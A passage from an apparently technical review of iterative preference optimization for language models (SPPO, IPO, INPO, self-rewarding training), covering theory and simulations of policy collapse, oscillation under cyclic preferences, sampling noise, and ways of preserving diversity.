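A more useful control would shrink every target by the same constant. Responses from one model to one prompt tend to be similar, so the formula probably shrinks nearly all the targets, which partly has the same effect as lowering $\eta$. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from identifying the right pairs.

Similarity is also an imperfect sign that a verdict is arbitrary. Two proofs may differ by one minus sign that makes one of them wrong, and a general embedding network would give them nearly identical embeddings. The paper acknowledges this, limits its claims to general text, and notes that the formula can weaken a training signal but not reverse it. S-SPPO did no visible harm on GSM8K, where it scored 78.9% with Llama against 78.2% for SPPO.

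The paper also proves that shrinking preserves the structure of the game, since a pair's two probabilities still sum to 1. SPPO's convergence rate therefore still holds, but for the equilibrium of the altered game. However, the proof shrinks each pair's probabilities according to that pair's own similarity, while the experiments shrink a whole win rate according to the similarity of one pair.

### What theory proves about many rounds

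Repeated training can lose diversity even if the judge makes no errors. Chen and colleagues, whose theorems on sampling distributions came up in the discussion of IPO, also study what happens when IPO's exact update runs for many rounds. In their model, $\alpha$ is the share of the log-ratio that carries over from the last round, and $\lambda$ is the share of training responses that come from the current policy. SPPO's exact update corresponds to $\alpha = \lambda = 1$.

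Suppose the judge ranks the responses consistently, and its preferences are at least as strong between responses further apart in the ranking. At $\alpha = 1$, the policy eventually produces only the top response, however slight the judge's preferences are. At $\alpha < 1$, every response keeps some probability, but the policy gets closer to producing only one response as $\eta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows.

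Cyclic preferences cause oscillation instead. Take rock, paper and scissors, with each beating the next with probability $\frac12 + a$. The balanced policy is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

At $\alpha = 1$, any cycle satisfies the condition. With INPO's settings ($\alpha = 2/3$, $\lambda = 1$, $\eta = 200$), the condition holds once each response in the cycle beats the next more than 50.7% of the time. If training only achieves an effective $\eta$ of 10, the threshold rises to about 63%.

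SPPO's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the average of the policies from all rounds. That average can approach the equilibrium while the latest policy, the one a developer would release, circles around it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that an "optimistic" version of the multiplicative update makes the latest policy converge to the equilibrium too, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

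The theorems on collapse and oscillation assume exact preference probabilities. To test the effect of sampling noise, the researchers who developed the two-dial model estimated each probability from five simulated verdicts and ran the update for 3,000 rounds on sets of four responses. Collapse and oscillation still occurred, but their timing and strength varied a lot between draws. The researchers drew the verdicts once and reused them, so the same sampling errors recurred in every round. Five verdicts cannot tie, so one of two equally good responses would get an estimate of at least 0.6. At $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, that response would have at least 95% of the probability after 30 rounds. With fresh verdicts each round, its lead would rise and fall randomly instead. A developer who trains for several rounds on a fixed set of comparisons has the same problem.

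New verdicts cannot correct an error about a response that the policy no longer writes. A response with a probability of 1% appears in only about 5% of groups of five. Two theoretical papers on reinforcement learning show that such a loss can become permanent. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) considers a choice between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0, where the training rule compares rewards with a baseline below zero. Even a reward of 0 is above that baseline, so the rule reinforces the worse action whenever the policy tries it, and an unlucky start can lead the policy to choose it forever. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows more generally that a method must not commit too quickly to a poor action that it happens to keep sampling. Win rates give some protection because identical responses should tie and produce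 no update, but this protection is weaker if the judge gives confident wins to near-identical responses.

A good response can become less likely during training even without sampling noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which the starting model is twice as likely to write the second-best response as the best one. Ordinary policy-gradient training with exact rewards first shifts probability from the worthless responses to the second-best, because more likely responses gain probability faster. The best response becomes exponentially less likely before it recovers. With only a few samples per prompt, it might never be sampled again.

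Errors grow faster still when the model judges itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy whose reward for a response is the log-probability it already gives that response. Each exact update raises the probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them. If the power is 2 and three responses start at 40%, 30% and 30%, the first rises to 47%, then 61%, then 83% over three rounds. Its log-odds against each of the other two double every round, so a lead that began by chance grows exponentially.

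Fu and colleagues prove that the starting model's influence on their error bound fades exponentially with the number of rounds, and that the remaining error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons per round. The theorem counts training as successful when the policy gives nearly all its probability to its own most likely response. More comparisons make this outcome more certain, whether or not that response is good.

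*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) simulates a related case, in which a model trains on the majority vote of three of its own answers. The simulated model starts with exactly balanced preferences, so only sampling noise can push it towards giving the same answer to every problem, which happens in some runs. Real models may be more stable. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studies whether specific traits grow when a model trains repeatedly on its own output and, as its title indicates, finds that repetition mostly changes little. It also cites 2024 work that proves repeated training amplifies a model's existing biases and tests this with DPO on the bias towards length.

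Disagreement between judges can preserve diversity if training copies the winners instead of maximising the win rate. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that generates several candidates, lets a judge pick one, and retrains to imitate the picks. With one fixed judge, the model collapses onto whatever that judge likes best. With two judges that like different things, one chosen at random for each pick, it settles on a stable mixture. If the first judge makes 60% of the picks and neither judge likes the other's favourites at all, the first judge's favourites end up with 60% of the probability. If each judge gives the other's favourites up to a tenth of the weight it gives its own, that share lies between 56% and 67%.

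SPPO's exact update instead averages the same two judges' verdicts first, so the majority's favourites beat the others 60% of the time in every round. At $\eta = 1$, the favourites' log-odds rise by 0.1 per round, so from an even start they have 95% of the probability after 30 rounds.
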